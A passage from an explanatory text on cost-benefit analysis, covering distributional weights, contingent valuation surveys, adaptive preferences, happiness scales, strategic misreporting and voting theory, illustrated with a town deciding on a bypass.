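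All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and the two most recent editors of its journal signed a letter opposing the weights. Their agreement is good evidence that the weights departed from accepted practice, but weaker evidence that the weights were wrong, since the choice is partly ethical. Viscusi wanted agencies to report gains and losses for a standard set of income groups and let politicians decide whether to favour one group over another. He predicted in 2023 that a Republican or centrist Democratic administration would drop the weights, and the Trump administration did.

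### Should the tax system redistribute instead?

Viscusi's example of the \$25,000 house illustrates a general argument against weights, which is that if we want to help people on low incomes, we should give them money. Suppose, for simplicity, that people would pay as much to prevent a loss as they would ask to accept it. Instead of building the bypass, the town could take 5,000 from Carl, give 3,500 to Ana and 1,200 to Ben, and spend 300 on administration. Everyone would be better off than with the bypass, because Carl would rather pay 5,000 than lose peace worth 6,000 to him, and Ana and Ben would get more than the bypass is worth to them.

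Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser made the general case in 1979 that distributional goals should affect taxes but not the choice of public projects. Taxes discourage work, but Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that redistribution by other means does too. If public decisions go against people more often as their incomes rise, people have less reason to earn more, just as they would under a higher tax. Choosing projects by giving more weight to poorer people's gains therefore has the same effect on work, and it also wastes resources on projects that cost more than they are worth.

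The argument works only if someone actually makes the transfer. A town council can choose the route of a road, but it usually can't set income taxes. If it rejects the bypass because a transfer would be better, and the national government then does nothing, Ana still has the lorries and gets no money. The compensation test has the same weakness, except that its hypothetical payment goes to Carl instead of Ana.

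A real transfer would also have to reach the right people. The government can tell from income tax who earns 25,000, but not who lives beside lorries. If it paid 3,500 to everyone on Ana's income, it would spend far more than the bypass is worth, mostly on people who live on quiet streets. It could pay only Ana's street, but then every project would need a new scheme with its own costs. In the bypass case, Carl would pay up to 6,000 and Ana and Ben need 4,000, so the transfer is better than the road only if less than a third of the money is lost in the process.

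There may be no suitable transfer if people ask more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it. If Carl would pay 3,500 to stop the road and Ana and Ben would want 4,500 to give it up, the town can't take enough from him to compensate them. Zachary Liscow adds a political difficulty, arguing that voters think about taxes and public services separately, so they don't support larger cash transfers to make up for an unequal distribution of roads and clinics.

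The case for leaving redistribution to taxes is strongest when the same government controls both the project and the tax system, and when the benefits are as easy to replace as a cheap house. It is much weaker for a council deciding about Ana's street under existing taxes. That council could use weights and still check whether a direct payment would do more for Ana at a lower cost to Carl.

### One value for every life

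Governments already depart from willingness to pay when they value safety. US agencies use about \$12 million as the value of a statistical life for everyone, whatever their income. The value of a statistical life is the amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose workers accept an extra \$1,200 a year for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. Ten thousand such workers receive \$12 million in total, and on average one of them dies, so the value is \$12 million.

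Richer people will generally pay more to reduce the same risk. If this amount rises by $\eta$ per cent when income rises by 1 per cent, and $V$ is the value for someone on the median income, then a person on income $y$ has their own value of

$$V\left(\frac{y}{y_{\text{med}}}\right)^{\eta}.$$

To replace it with $V$, we multiply it by $(y/y_{\text{med}})^{-\eta}$. This is the formula for a distributional weight, with $\eta$ in place of $\varepsilon$. An agency that uses one value for everyone therefore already gives more weight to poorer people's willingness to pay.

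The draft of Circular A-4 overlooked this and would have weighted the uniform value a second time. The final version told agencies not to weight it again, on the ground that $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ were equal and the uniform value therefore already contained the whole weight. Viscusi agreed that the draft counted income twice, but rejected the claim that $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ were equal. Most studies of wages for risky jobs put $\eta$ between 0.5 and 0.7, though a few find 1.4 or more. The table below shows what each approach implies if $\eta$ is 0.6 and $\varepsilon$ is 1.4.

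| Value of preventing one expected death | Income \$25,000 | Income \$200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Own willingness to pay | \$6.2 million | \$21.6 million |
| One value for everyone | \$12 million | \$12 million |
| Own willingness to pay, weighted by income | \$28.9 million | \$5.5 million |
| One value for everyone, weighted again | \$55.9 million | \$3.0 million |

An agency that applied the weights consistently would use the third row and value preventing a poor person's death more than five times as highly as preventing a rich person's. Few people would accept that, even if they think an extra dollar matters much more to the poor. Viscusi defends the uniform value by arguing that all lives matter equally when the public is paying. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't come from adding up utilities.

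The choice has large consequences because reductions in the risk of death make up the largest share of the benefits of US regulation. It can also help people on low incomes without explicit weights. Viscusi and James Hamilton studied 150 hazardous waste sites and found that choosing clean-ups by comparing costs with benefits would have cost less than the existing policy and protected people better, especially minorities. Officials had been giving priority to sites that attracted political and media attention, but many of the most dangerous sites were in densely populated minority areas, where a clean-up would protect more people.

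Whether a uniform value helps poorer people also depends on who pays. If taxpayers in general fund a safer road through a poor district, the residents get more protection than their own willingness to pay would justify. But if the residents cover the cost through higher rents or bus fares, using a value of \$12 million can make them buy safety at almost twice the price they would choose. They might have preferred to spend that money on moving to a quieter street or seeing a dentist.

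## Collecting valuations from people who answer honestly

Weights and compensation tests take people's figures as given. If Ana's weight is 4.66 and she overstates her gain by 500, the weighted total comes out 2,330 too high. She could make this mistake without lying, because hardly anyone has ever bought a street without lorries, and an honest answer may be little better than a guess. This section assumes that everyone in the town tells the truth as they see it.

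### How a contingent valuation survey works

Economists often infer values from purchases, for example by comparing house prices on quiet and noisy roads. But a person in Texas may care about a bay in Alaska that she will never visit, and nothing she buys shows how much. Economists call the value she places on the bay passive-use or non-use value. Contingent valuation surveys describe an imaginary market for such a good and ask people what they would pay. According to a guide by MARBEFES (2026), a European marine research project, the main advantage of these surveys is that they can measure non-use values, and the main disadvantage is that the market is hypothetical.

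For the bypass, the analyst would draw a random sample of households. An interviewer would describe the main street today, what will happen to it without a bypass, and what the bypass would change. The interviewer would then explain how the household would pay, say through a yearly addition to local tax. The interviewer could ask for the most the household would pay (an open-ended question) or whether it would pay a specific amount, which the analyst varies at random between households (a referendum question). Follow-up questions would cover the reasons for the answer, the household's income and whether the respondent believed the description.

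With referendum answers, the analyst has to work out the average from the share of people who say yes at each amount. If $P(t)$ is the share willing to pay at least $t$, and nobody's value is negative, average willingness to pay is the area under that curve:

$$\text{average} = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,dt.$$

Suppose the town gets these answers.

| Yearly tax offered | Share saying yes | Least this step adds to the average |
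|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 20 × 0.70 = 14 |
| 50 | 45% | 30 × 0.45 = 13.5 |
| 100 | 25% | 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 |
| 200 | 10% | 100 × 0.10 = 10 |
| Total | | 50 |

The average is at least 50, which comes to 200,000 a year for 4,000 households. But if the analyst also offers 1,000 and the same 10 per cent say yes, the minimum rises from 50 to 130. A few people who agree to very large amounts can therefore dominate the result. This happened in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), which asked people about programmes to limit the damage from oil spills. In the yes-or-no version, 34 per cent of those offered \$1,000 agreed to pay it, which alone contributes at least \$340 to the average. In the open-ended version, only 3 per cent named \$1,000 or more. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that even the random assignment of amounts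 to households can noticeably change the estimate.

### Stated and actual payments

The Exxon Valdez tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and these surveys became a matter for the courts because of the dispute over what Exxon owed for lost passive-use value. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates whether it could rely on them. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, looked for experiments that compared what people said with what they did. In one, John Duffield and David Patterson asked some people whether they would contribute money to keep water in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked others to contribute on the spot. More people offered to contribute when the question was hypothetical, but the amounts they named were similar to those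 that real contributors gave, so the error was mostly in how many people said yes.

Later researchers pooled many such comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, covers 83 observations from 28 studies and reports a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments of 1.35, though a few ratios were far higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, reports that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

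Honest respondents can overstate what they would pay if they don't think about what else the money could buy. Arrow and colleagues imagine someone who would pay \$100 to reduce the risk of an oil spill, but lowers the figure when asked which purchases they would give up. People may also answer as if the programme they are asked about were the only one. A household might pay \$50 to prevent one spill, but it could hardly pay \$50 for every spill, polluted well and hazy view in the country.

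Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed 131 studies and found that several survey features reduce the bias. A "cheap talk" script warns respondents beforehand that people tend to overstate their valuations. A consequentiality script tells them that their answers may affect the decision. A certainty follow-up asks how sure they are of their answers, so that the analyst can count only the confident yeses.

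If Ana, Ben and Carl all exaggerated by the same factor, the sign of the bypass total would stay the same. But exaggeration can mislead an analyst who compares survey answers with a real price. If households say the road is worth 200,000 a year but would actually pay half that, it looks worthwhile at a cost of 150,000 when it isn't. Dividing every answer by two wouldn't reliably fix this, because the degree of exaggeration varies so much between studies.

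### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

An honest answer should also depend on the amount of the good being valued. Desvousges and colleagues tested this with funding from Exxon, which expected the government to use a contingent valuation study against it. They gave 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl that die in waste-oil ponds in the southwestern United States. Wire-net covers over the ponds would prevent the deaths, and consumers would pay for them through higher prices. The three versions differed only in the number of birds saved each year.

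| Birds saved each year | Usable answers | Average willingness to pay | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | \$80 | \$25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | \$78 | \$25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | \$88 | \$25 |

The differences were not statistically significant. At these averages, a bird is worth 4 cents to each respondent in the smallest programme and less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest. People might reasonably care less about a second 2,000 birds than about the first, but it is hard to see why they should care hardly at all about the 198,000 birds beyond the first 2,000.

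The wording may partly explain the result. The questionnaires described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", and Arrow and colleagues note that respondents may have treated both as roughly nothing. Also, only 71 per cent of the answers were usable after the researchers removed refusals, protests and extreme amounts. But the researchers found the same insensitivity in their oil-spill survey. Under both question formats, people would pay no more to limit the damage from all spills than from small ones.

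Respondents may have been putting a price on the cause, or on the satisfaction of supporting it, which economists call a warm glow. If so, multiplying the average by the number of households gives a large sum that has little to do with the value of the birds. Richard Carson, one of the method's leading defenders, replied that the critics had chosen unrepresentative cases. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys* he pointed to more than 30 tests with independent samples, most of which he read as showing that people do respond to size.

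More recent evidence is still mixed. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians about preventing Arctic oil spills of four sizes, and their initial analysis was ambiguous about whether valuations depended on the size of the spill. Carl would hear the lorries, so he could probably tell 20 a night from 200. Insensitivity to scope is therefore probably worse for distant birds than for noise at home.

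### Asking Carl the other question

Carl wants 6,000 to put up with the bypass, but he would pay only 3,500 to stop it. Both answers can be honest, and the result depends on which one is used.

| | Carl's willingness to accept | Carl's willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3,000 | +3,000 |
| Ben | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Carl | −6,000 | −3,500 |
| Total | −2,000 | +500 |

The sign changes whenever Carl's asking price is more than 1.5 times what he would pay, and such gaps are common. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found that the ratio of asking price to willingness to pay averaged 3.28 across many kinds of goods and 6.23 for environmental goods, as reported in *Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services* (Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues, 2020). At 6.23, Carl would pay less than 1,000 to stop the road. For healthcare, Rotteveel and colleagues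 used individual data from six papers and estimated a smaller ratio of 1.86, or 1.70 after adjusting for age, sex and income, though the result depended heavily on how they treated people who answered zero.

Standard theory predicts some of the gap. Carl's wealth limits what he can pay, and if no amount of money can buy him anything like a quiet garden, he may reasonably ask a great deal for it. Psychologists add that people judge changes from where they are now and feel losses more sharply than equal gains. Tunçel and Hammitt found that the gap shrinks when people have experience trading the good and when the survey or experiment gives them a reason to state their true value, which suggests that part of the gap comes from mistakes.

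Loss aversion may explain less of the gap between buying and selling prices than many economists thought. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, had 4,000 American adults buy and sell lottery tickets for real stakes. As usual, people asked more to sell a ticket than they would pay to buy one, but this gap had little connection with how averse they were to losses in risky choices. What people would pay for a ticket was also, at best, weakly correlated with what they would accept for it. The town therefore can't ask Carl only one of these questions and use a standard ratio to work out his answer to the other.

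If Carl has a right to quiet, the town should ask how much money he would accept to give it up. Arrow and colleagues agreed that this is the correct measure for damage already done, but recommended asking about willingness to pay because it gives lower and less erratic figures. They called this the conservative choice, which it is in a lawsuit, where a lower figure protects the defendant from an inflated claim. In the bypass case, a lower figure would make Carl's loss look smaller and help to get the road built.

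### The NOAA panel and the dispute since

Arrow and colleagues decided that contingent valuation could be "the starting point of a judicial process" if the survey met strict conditions. It should use personal interviews and a referendum question, describe the programme accurately, and remind people of substitutes and of their other expenses. Respondents should be able to decline to vote, and interviewers should ask them to explain their answers. Arrow and colleagues would call a survey unreliable if many people refused to answer, misunderstood the task or disbelieved the scenario, or if their answers did not vary enough with the size of the damage. They also noted that market researchers estimate relative demand better than absolute demand, and so suggested that experts value a few standard oil spills. Later surveys could then ask whether a new spill was worse than one of these.

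Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996) tested the panel's requirements in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?* and found that people would pay more to prevent greater damage. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), the economist Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Daniel Hausman) argued that two decades of research had still failed to solve three problems: hypothetical bias, the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept, and insensitivity to size. He thought that respondents often have no settled preference and invent an answer on the spot, and that government would do better to rely on experts and legislators than on such numbers.

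Carson replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that leaving out a value amounts to setting it at zero. An agency that counts the value of a dam's electricity but not the value of the valley has still made a judgment about the valley, and probably a worse one than a careful survey would give. He also thought critics gave too much weight to badly designed studies.

Carson is right about the zero, but his argument doesn't show that a survey's figure is closer to the truth. A figure of \$80 per household can't be right for both 2,000 birds and 200,000, so it would be too high for one programme or too low for the other. Hausman's objection is weaker where people know the good well. The OECD still describes validity as the central debate about the method. Researchers also disagree about how strongly answers must respond to the size of the good, the subject of *On the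 adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016). A statistically detectable difference is a weak requirement, because answers could meet it even if people would pay only 5 per cent more to prevent a hundred times as much damage.

### Benefits that nobody notices

Even a perfect survey can collect only what people know about their own gains. Suppose the bypass also shortens the journeys of 3,000 other drivers by a few seconds, which is worth 1 a year to each driver. If they would all honestly value it at 0, the survey total would stay at −2,000, although the true total would be +1,000.

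Gains too small to feel should still count, although Edgeworth's unit, the smallest noticeable increment of pleasure, suggests otherwise. If the town makes thirty such improvements, each driver saves several minutes and notices. Counting each improvement as zero would give a total of zero despite that noticeable gain, and the town could change the value of a scheme just by dividing it into stages. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) lists the neglect of imperceptible effects among the common mistakes in moral arithmetic.

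Prevented harms are hard to see for a different reason. If the bypass prevents one serious accident every ten years on the main street, nobody will know that they were the one it saved. Before the bypass is built, people can value a lower risk, but only if they have some idea of what would happen without it. Surveys often leave out this information, as Jusypenko observes in *What Happens Without Conservation?*, a paper on how people value the renovation of old buildings. If Ana assumes that lorry traffic will fall by itself while Carl assumes it will double, they are valuing different projects. Arrow and colleagues point out that telling people the facts may not be enough, because some will still believe that officials always make things sound better than they are.

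Nobody can report a benefit that science hasn't yet discovered. A survey in 1960 would have found little demand for taking lead out of petrol, because few parents suspected that everyday exposure could harm a child's mind. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues published their influential study linking lead in children's teeth to lower test scores.

In such cases, the town can split the question, as it could when Ana and Carl disagreed about the odds. Engineers and doctors estimate the seconds saved, the accidents avoided and the sleep lost, and residents say how much these matter to them. The total still includes any errors in the experts' estimates.

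### Wants that shrink to fit

Suppose Edith lives next door to Ana and has had lorries outside her window for forty years. She no longer thinks about quiet, and says the bypass is worth 100 to her. If her gain is really as large as Ana's, the total should be +1,000, but with her answer it is −1,900.

Philosophers call preferences like hers adaptive. Amartya Sen argued that people who have little hope of improvement learn to want less, so a sum of satisfied desires can hide serious deprivation. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water,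 but did not regard this as a grievance. After a government programme brought them together and told them about other ways of living, they began to demand water and electricity.

Pivato's *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010) lists several ways to respond. The town could use the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and rational, or "laundered" preferences, which overrule the wishes of a contented slave. It could also measure things like health, education and freedom instead of preferences. Each of these requires someone to decide what Edith ought to want, or which goods matter and how much. Harriet Baber objects in *Adaptive Preference* (2007) that many of the women in such examples would gladly take something better but have made the best of bad options, so their wants aren't distorted. On her account, the town has mistaken Edith's resignation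 for satisfaction, and only needs to ask her about an option she believes she could have.

That reply explains why the women in Andhra Pradesh changed their demands so quickly, but it doesn't help with someone who has been offered an alternative, understands it and still turns it down. Adaptation also affects losses. If Carl stops noticing the lorries after two years, his real loss may be smaller than he predicted. But if he still sleeps badly, his own report will be too favourable to the road.

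### Counting one gain twice

Ben's 1,000 may include 400 for the sake of Ana's lungs. This matters if, for example, Carl would accept 3,800. The stated figures then total +200, which suggests that Ana and Ben could compensate him.

They can't, if Ben cares about Ana's welfare as she sees it. Once Ana pays her full 3,000, she is no better off than before, so Ben has no reason to pay for her sake and will pay only the 600 that the road is worth to him directly. Together they can raise 3,600. If Ana pays less, Ben has some reason to contribute for her sake, but as long as he values her gain at less than its full amount, he adds less than she saves. The correct total is −200.

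The result changes if Ben cares about Ana's lungs rather than her welfare in general. He might want her to breathe clean air even if she would rather have the money. Paying for the road doesn't cancel that benefit, so a sum of preferences should include his 400. A sum of well-being should include it only if her cleaner air makes Ben's own life go better. Ben may instead be paying for the warm glow that worries Arrow and colleagues, a feeling of generosity that he would get from any other good cause.

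Ben may also feel sorry for Carl. If the interviewer describes Ana's asthma but doesn't mention Carl's garden, Ben's valuation will include his sympathy for Ana but not for Carl.

Analysts can double count even when sympathy plays no part in people's valuations. Ana's house may rise in price because the lorries have gone. If she includes this rise in her 3,000 and the analyst adds the increase in house prices as a separate benefit, the total includes the same quiet twice.

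### Rating life instead of pricing the road

The town could avoid the payment question by asking people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, then comparing the answers of people who live beside busy roads with those of people who live beside quiet ones. Carl then doesn't have to predict how noise will affect him, and nobody needs to know why their rating changed. If researchers estimate that the bypass would raise Ana's score by 0.3 and Ben's by 0.05, and lower Carl's by 0.2, the total is +0.15 points. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing suggests valuing one point for one person for one year at £13,000, whatever their income.

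These ratings miss some things that payment questions can capture, such as concern for a bay in Alaska. Adaptation is still a problem, since Edith may give herself an 8. The ratings also rely on people using the scale in the same way.

Researchers can test that assumption by asking everyone to rate the same thing. Gary King and colleagues did this in 2004 with short descriptions of imaginary people. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents rated theirs, but many Chinese respondents also rated themselves below an imaginary person with no say at all. Correcting for differences in how respondents used the scale reversed the ranking of the two countries. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked about 3,350 people online calibration questions that had the same objective answer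 for everyone. They found large differences in scale use, and correcting for them changed some standard findings about well-being but not others.

### When the scale decides the ranking

Even if everyone uses the scale identically, the answers show which category a person is in, but not how far apart the categories are. Suppose residents of two streets choose between three answers.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if scored 1, 2.5, 3 |
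|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | 30% | 20% | 50% | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| Hill road | 10% | 65% | 25% | 2.15 | 2.48 |

On the usual scoring, residents of the main street are happier. But if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is really three times as large as the next step up, residents of the hill road are happier.

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) how general this is. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve and that people choose a category according to where they fall on it. Suppose group A has average $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and group B has a lower average, $\mu_B$, but a larger spread, $\sigma_B$. The answers would be exactly the same if true happiness were $e^{cH}$ instead of $H$, for any positive $c$, because this keeps everyone in the same order. The average of $e^{cH}$ in a group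 is

$$e^{c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2},$$

so the wider spread helps group B, and B overtakes A once

$$c > \frac{2(\mu_A-\mu_B)}{\sigma_B^2-\sigma_A^2}.$$

If B has the smaller spread, a scale that stretches out the unhappy end reverses the ranking instead. The ranking is safe from such reversals only when the two spreads are exactly equal. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known results from happiness research, including comparisons between countries, and found they could reverse every one this way.

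How serious this is depends on how strange the new scale has to be. If A's average is higher by 0.1, and the standard deviations are 1 for A and 1.1 for B, then $c$ has to exceed about 0.95. On that scale, moving from one unit above zero to two adds about 17 times as much happiness as moving from two units below to one below. Few people would believe that without evidence. If A leads by only 0.02, the required ratio is 1.8, which is quite possible. In a 2020 reply of this kind, Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued that many reversals are either impossible or require people to use the scale very unevenly.

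Le-Yu Chen and colleagues proposed comparing medians, whose order stays the same however the scale is stretched. Medians can show whether the typical resident of one street is happier than the typical resident of another, but a utilitarian needs the total, which they don't give. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer's *Happy Times* (2023) uses response times as another source of evidence. People answer faster when they are far from the border between two categories, so response times help indicate where they are within a category. The usual assumptions failed in some cases, but the evidence overall supported the conventional conclusions.

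### Checks on honest answers

An analyst can test the town's figures without suspecting anyone of lying. The simplest test is to ask different groups to value different versions of the project. If one group values a bypass that removes 50 lorries a day and another values one that removes 500, their answers should differ by a plausible amount. In a stricter test, one group values the quieter street alone, a second values a new crossing assuming the street is already quiet, and a third values both together. The first two averages should add up to roughly the third. If they add up to much more, people are probably valuing the general cause each time rather than the specific improvement.

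Some households will refuse the exercise or answer zero because they think somebody else should pay. Frey and Pirscher's *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation* reports that about 20 per cent of respondents across many studies protest in this way, and that researchers haven't settled whether leaving them out causes more bias than keeping them in. The analyst should therefore calculate the total with and without them. The analyst can also ask people who stand to lose what they would pay to avoid the loss and what they would accept as compensation, and report whether the total's sign depends on which answer is used.

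Follow-up questions can catch other mistakes. The town can ask Carl how many lorries he expects at night, and ask Ben what the road would be worth to him if Ana moved away. It can ask people who say they would pay 200 what they would give up, and let them change their answer. Carl could also spend a week in a house beside a similar road before he names a figure. Where possible, the town can collect real money for something small, such as a trial weekend without lorries, and compare the payments with what a similar group says it would pay.

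Finally, the analyst can work out how large an error would change the decision. For the bypass, Carl's true loss would have to be below 4,000. If what the town learns about his sleep, his house and how much he is likely to adapt puts the loss between 5,000 and 8,000, the town doesn't need a more exact number. If the range is 3,000 to 7,000, the town needs better evidence about Carl before it relies on the total.

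## Dealing with exaggerated losses and concealed gains

A week in a house beside a busy road might show Carl what he would lose, but it gives him no reason to report that loss accurately to the town. Suppose the council builds the bypass whenever the reported total is above zero, and nobody pays or receives anything. Ana can get the bypass built by claiming any gain above 5,000. If she claims 10,000, Carl can stop it by claiming a loss of 11,000, and Ana can answer with 20,000. Neither has a reason to stop below the largest number the form allows. The council can't fix this by halving every claim, because people who expect that will double theirs.

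### Who exaggerates and who conceals

People make large claims in this case because they don't have to pay for them. If they have to pay for what they say they want, they have a reason to understate how much it is worth to them. Suppose the town is considering a pedestrian crossing that costs 2,000 and is worth 3,000 to Ana, 1,000 to Ben and nothing to Carl. The town will build it if the reported gains cover the cost, and will divide the cost in proportion to the gains each person reports.

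If both are honest, Ana pays 1,500 and Ben pays 500. But if Ben reports 0, the town still builds the crossing and Ana pays for all of it. Economists call Ben a free rider in this case, because he enjoys the crossing without paying his share. Ana can also understate her valuation. If she expects Ben to be honest, she can report 1,000 instead of 3,000 and pay only 1,000. If they both try this, the reports add up to 1,000, and the town doesn't build a crossing that is worth twice what it costs.

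Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that someone who pretends not to want a public good, such as a crossing, can still use it, whereas someone who does the same with bread goes without. Tideman and Plassmann (2016) write in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* that his pessimism persuaded many economists that looking for a solution was pointless.

Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, point out that people who expect to be compensated for whatever loss they report will exaggerate it. If Carl's real loss from the bypass were 3,500 and he knew that Ana and Ben had 4,000 between them to compensate him, he could claim 3,999 and the road would still be built.

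| Arrangement | What gainers are tempted to do | What losers are tempted to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays or receives anything | exaggerate | exaggerate |
| Gainers pay in proportion to their reported gains | conceal | exaggerate |
| Losers receive the loss they report, from outside funds | exaggerate | exaggerate, but not so much that they stop the project |
| Losers pay in proportion to their reported losses if they stop the project | exaggerate | conceal |

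So the town can't tell which way a report is likely to be wrong unless it knows who expects to pay. The temptation to misreport is the same for anyone whose report counts towards a total they care about, including people whose ratings train an AI model.

### Do people misreport when it pays?

Bohm (1972), in *Estimating the demand for public goods*, tested this with real money. In 1969, Swedish public broadcasting invited a random sample of 605 Stockholm residents to its premises and paid those who came 50 kronor, then about \$10. Researchers asked them the most they would pay to watch a new half-hour programme by two well-known comedians. They would see it if their answers added up to at least a cost of 500 kronor. Different groups heard different rules for what they would then have to pay.

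| What people would pay | Number of people | Average amount stated, in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| The amount they stated | 23 | 7.61 |
| A percentage of that amount | 29 | 8.84 |
| One of the other rules, chosen by lottery | 29 | 7.29 |
| 5 kronor, whatever they stated | 37 | 7.73 |
| Nothing | 39 | 8.78 |
| Purely hypothetical question | 54 | 10.19 |

If people lied whenever they stood to gain, the first group should have given low figures and the groups that paid 5 kronor or nothing should have given high ones. The differences between the first four groups were not statistically significant, and Bohm concluded that economists may have exaggerated the risk of misreporting.

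We can't conclude much more than that from the experiment. Nobody knew what the programme was really worth to each person, and the groups were so small and the answers so spread out that people could have exaggerated by a third without the test detecting it. The instructions also discouraged lying. People who would pay a fixed amount or nothing were told that honesty was something of a duty, and people who would pay in line with their answers were told that they might miss the programme if everyone understated. So the result may show how well people respond to a moral appeal, which is still useful for a town to know.

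Later experiments mostly measured what people contributed instead of what they said. Robyn Dawes and colleagues put 284 people into groups of about eight and let each choose privately between helping the group and keeping more money. The share who helped rose from 31 per cent when they couldn't discuss the choice to 72 per cent when they could. Friedrich Schneider and Werner Pommerehne offered students a chance to buy their professor's forthcoming book together, and found that the students understated what it was worth to them, but by much less than theory predicted. Oliver Kim and Mark Walker thought such results came from flaws in the experiments, so they designed one to avoid those flaws and found free riding.

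Across many experiments, people who play once typically contribute about half of what would be best for the group. They contribute less as they repeat the game and more if they can talk face to face. A council that asks neighbours about one road might therefore get fairly honest answers. It shouldn't expect the same from property developers who report gains to it every year and have thousands of kronor at stake instead of a few.

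### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because voting against the option you prefer can only help it lose.

Once the town adds the tunnel as an option, a voter can gain by voting dishonestly. As before, Ana ranks the options tunnel, bypass, no road; Ben ranks them bypass, no road, tunnel; and Carl ranks them no road, tunnel, bypass. Suppose each votes for one option and the tunnel wins ties. If all three vote honestly, they tie and the tunnel wins, which is Ben's last choice. If Ben votes for no road instead, his second choice wins two to one. Conitzer and Walsh use an example with the same structure in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*.

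Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved that this is a problem for almost every rule. Their theorem applies if there are at least three options, voters may have any ranking of them, and the rule always names one winner without using chance. Every such rule then has at least one of these defects:

- One particular voter's favourite always wins.
- Some option can never win, however people vote.
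- Someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

Collecting numbers instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains that Gibbard's result also covers systems in which people grade each option.

The theorem doesn't show how often anyone can gain by lying. Ben has to guess how Ana and Carl will vote, and in a large electorate his vote will rarely matter. Some researchers have looked for rules under which a successful lie is hard to work out. According to Conitzer and Walsh, the single transferable vote is one such rule. It eliminates the option with the fewest first choices in each round and passes its votes on. Finding a vote that makes a given option win is NP-hard under this rule, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But that gives little protection in a small town, where Ben can try all six possible rankings.

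Strategic voting can do harm even if everyone is equally good at it. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a popular option may lose because everyone expects it to, and then nobody finds out how popular it was. People also spend time working out how others will vote. If some people are better at strategic voting than others, those who answer truthfully lose influence to those who know more.

Using chance doesn't help much either. Gibbard showed in 1977 that any strategyproof rule involving chance must be a lottery over rules under which only one voter's ballot matters and rules under which only two options can win. The town could, for example, put the three ballots in a hat, draw one and follow it. Everyone would have a reason to be honest, but the council would ignore two of the three people, and a large loss would count for no more than a small one.

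### Capped scores and votes

A cap limits how much damage one person can do by exaggerating. If the town accepts no claim above 3,000, Carl can't stop the bypass by writing 1,000,000. But the cap also means that only half of his real loss is counted, so even if everyone is honest, the total becomes +1,000 and the town builds the road. Ben can also still exaggerate, by raising his claim from 1,000 to 3,000. With only two options, everyone has a reason to claim the limit, and the capped sum then gives the same result as a majority vote.

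With three options, people still have reasons to lie, but the best lie is harder to find. Suppose everyone scores their favourite option 10 and their least favourite 0.

| Honest scores | Tunnel | Bypass | No road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Carl | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 17 |

The no-road option wins. But Ben can lower his score for it from 7 to 0, which cuts its total to 10, so the bypass wins with 16. If Carl expects this, he can raise his score for the tunnel from 5 to 10. The tunnel then wins with 20, and Carl gets his second choice instead of his last. Since these scores already give everyone the same range, rescaling people's utilities before adding them wouldn't prevent such misreporting.

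The town could instead hold a majority vote between the bypass and no road, which gives nobody a reason to lie but ignores how much each person cares. Ignoring this matters less when strong feelings are equally common on both sides. Tideman and Tullock cite a 1943 result by Howard Bowen that majority rule is efficient if the strength of people's preferences is distributed symmetrically. The town's preferences aren't symmetric, because one person has a large loss and two have smaller gains. This pattern is typical of roads, airports and prisons.

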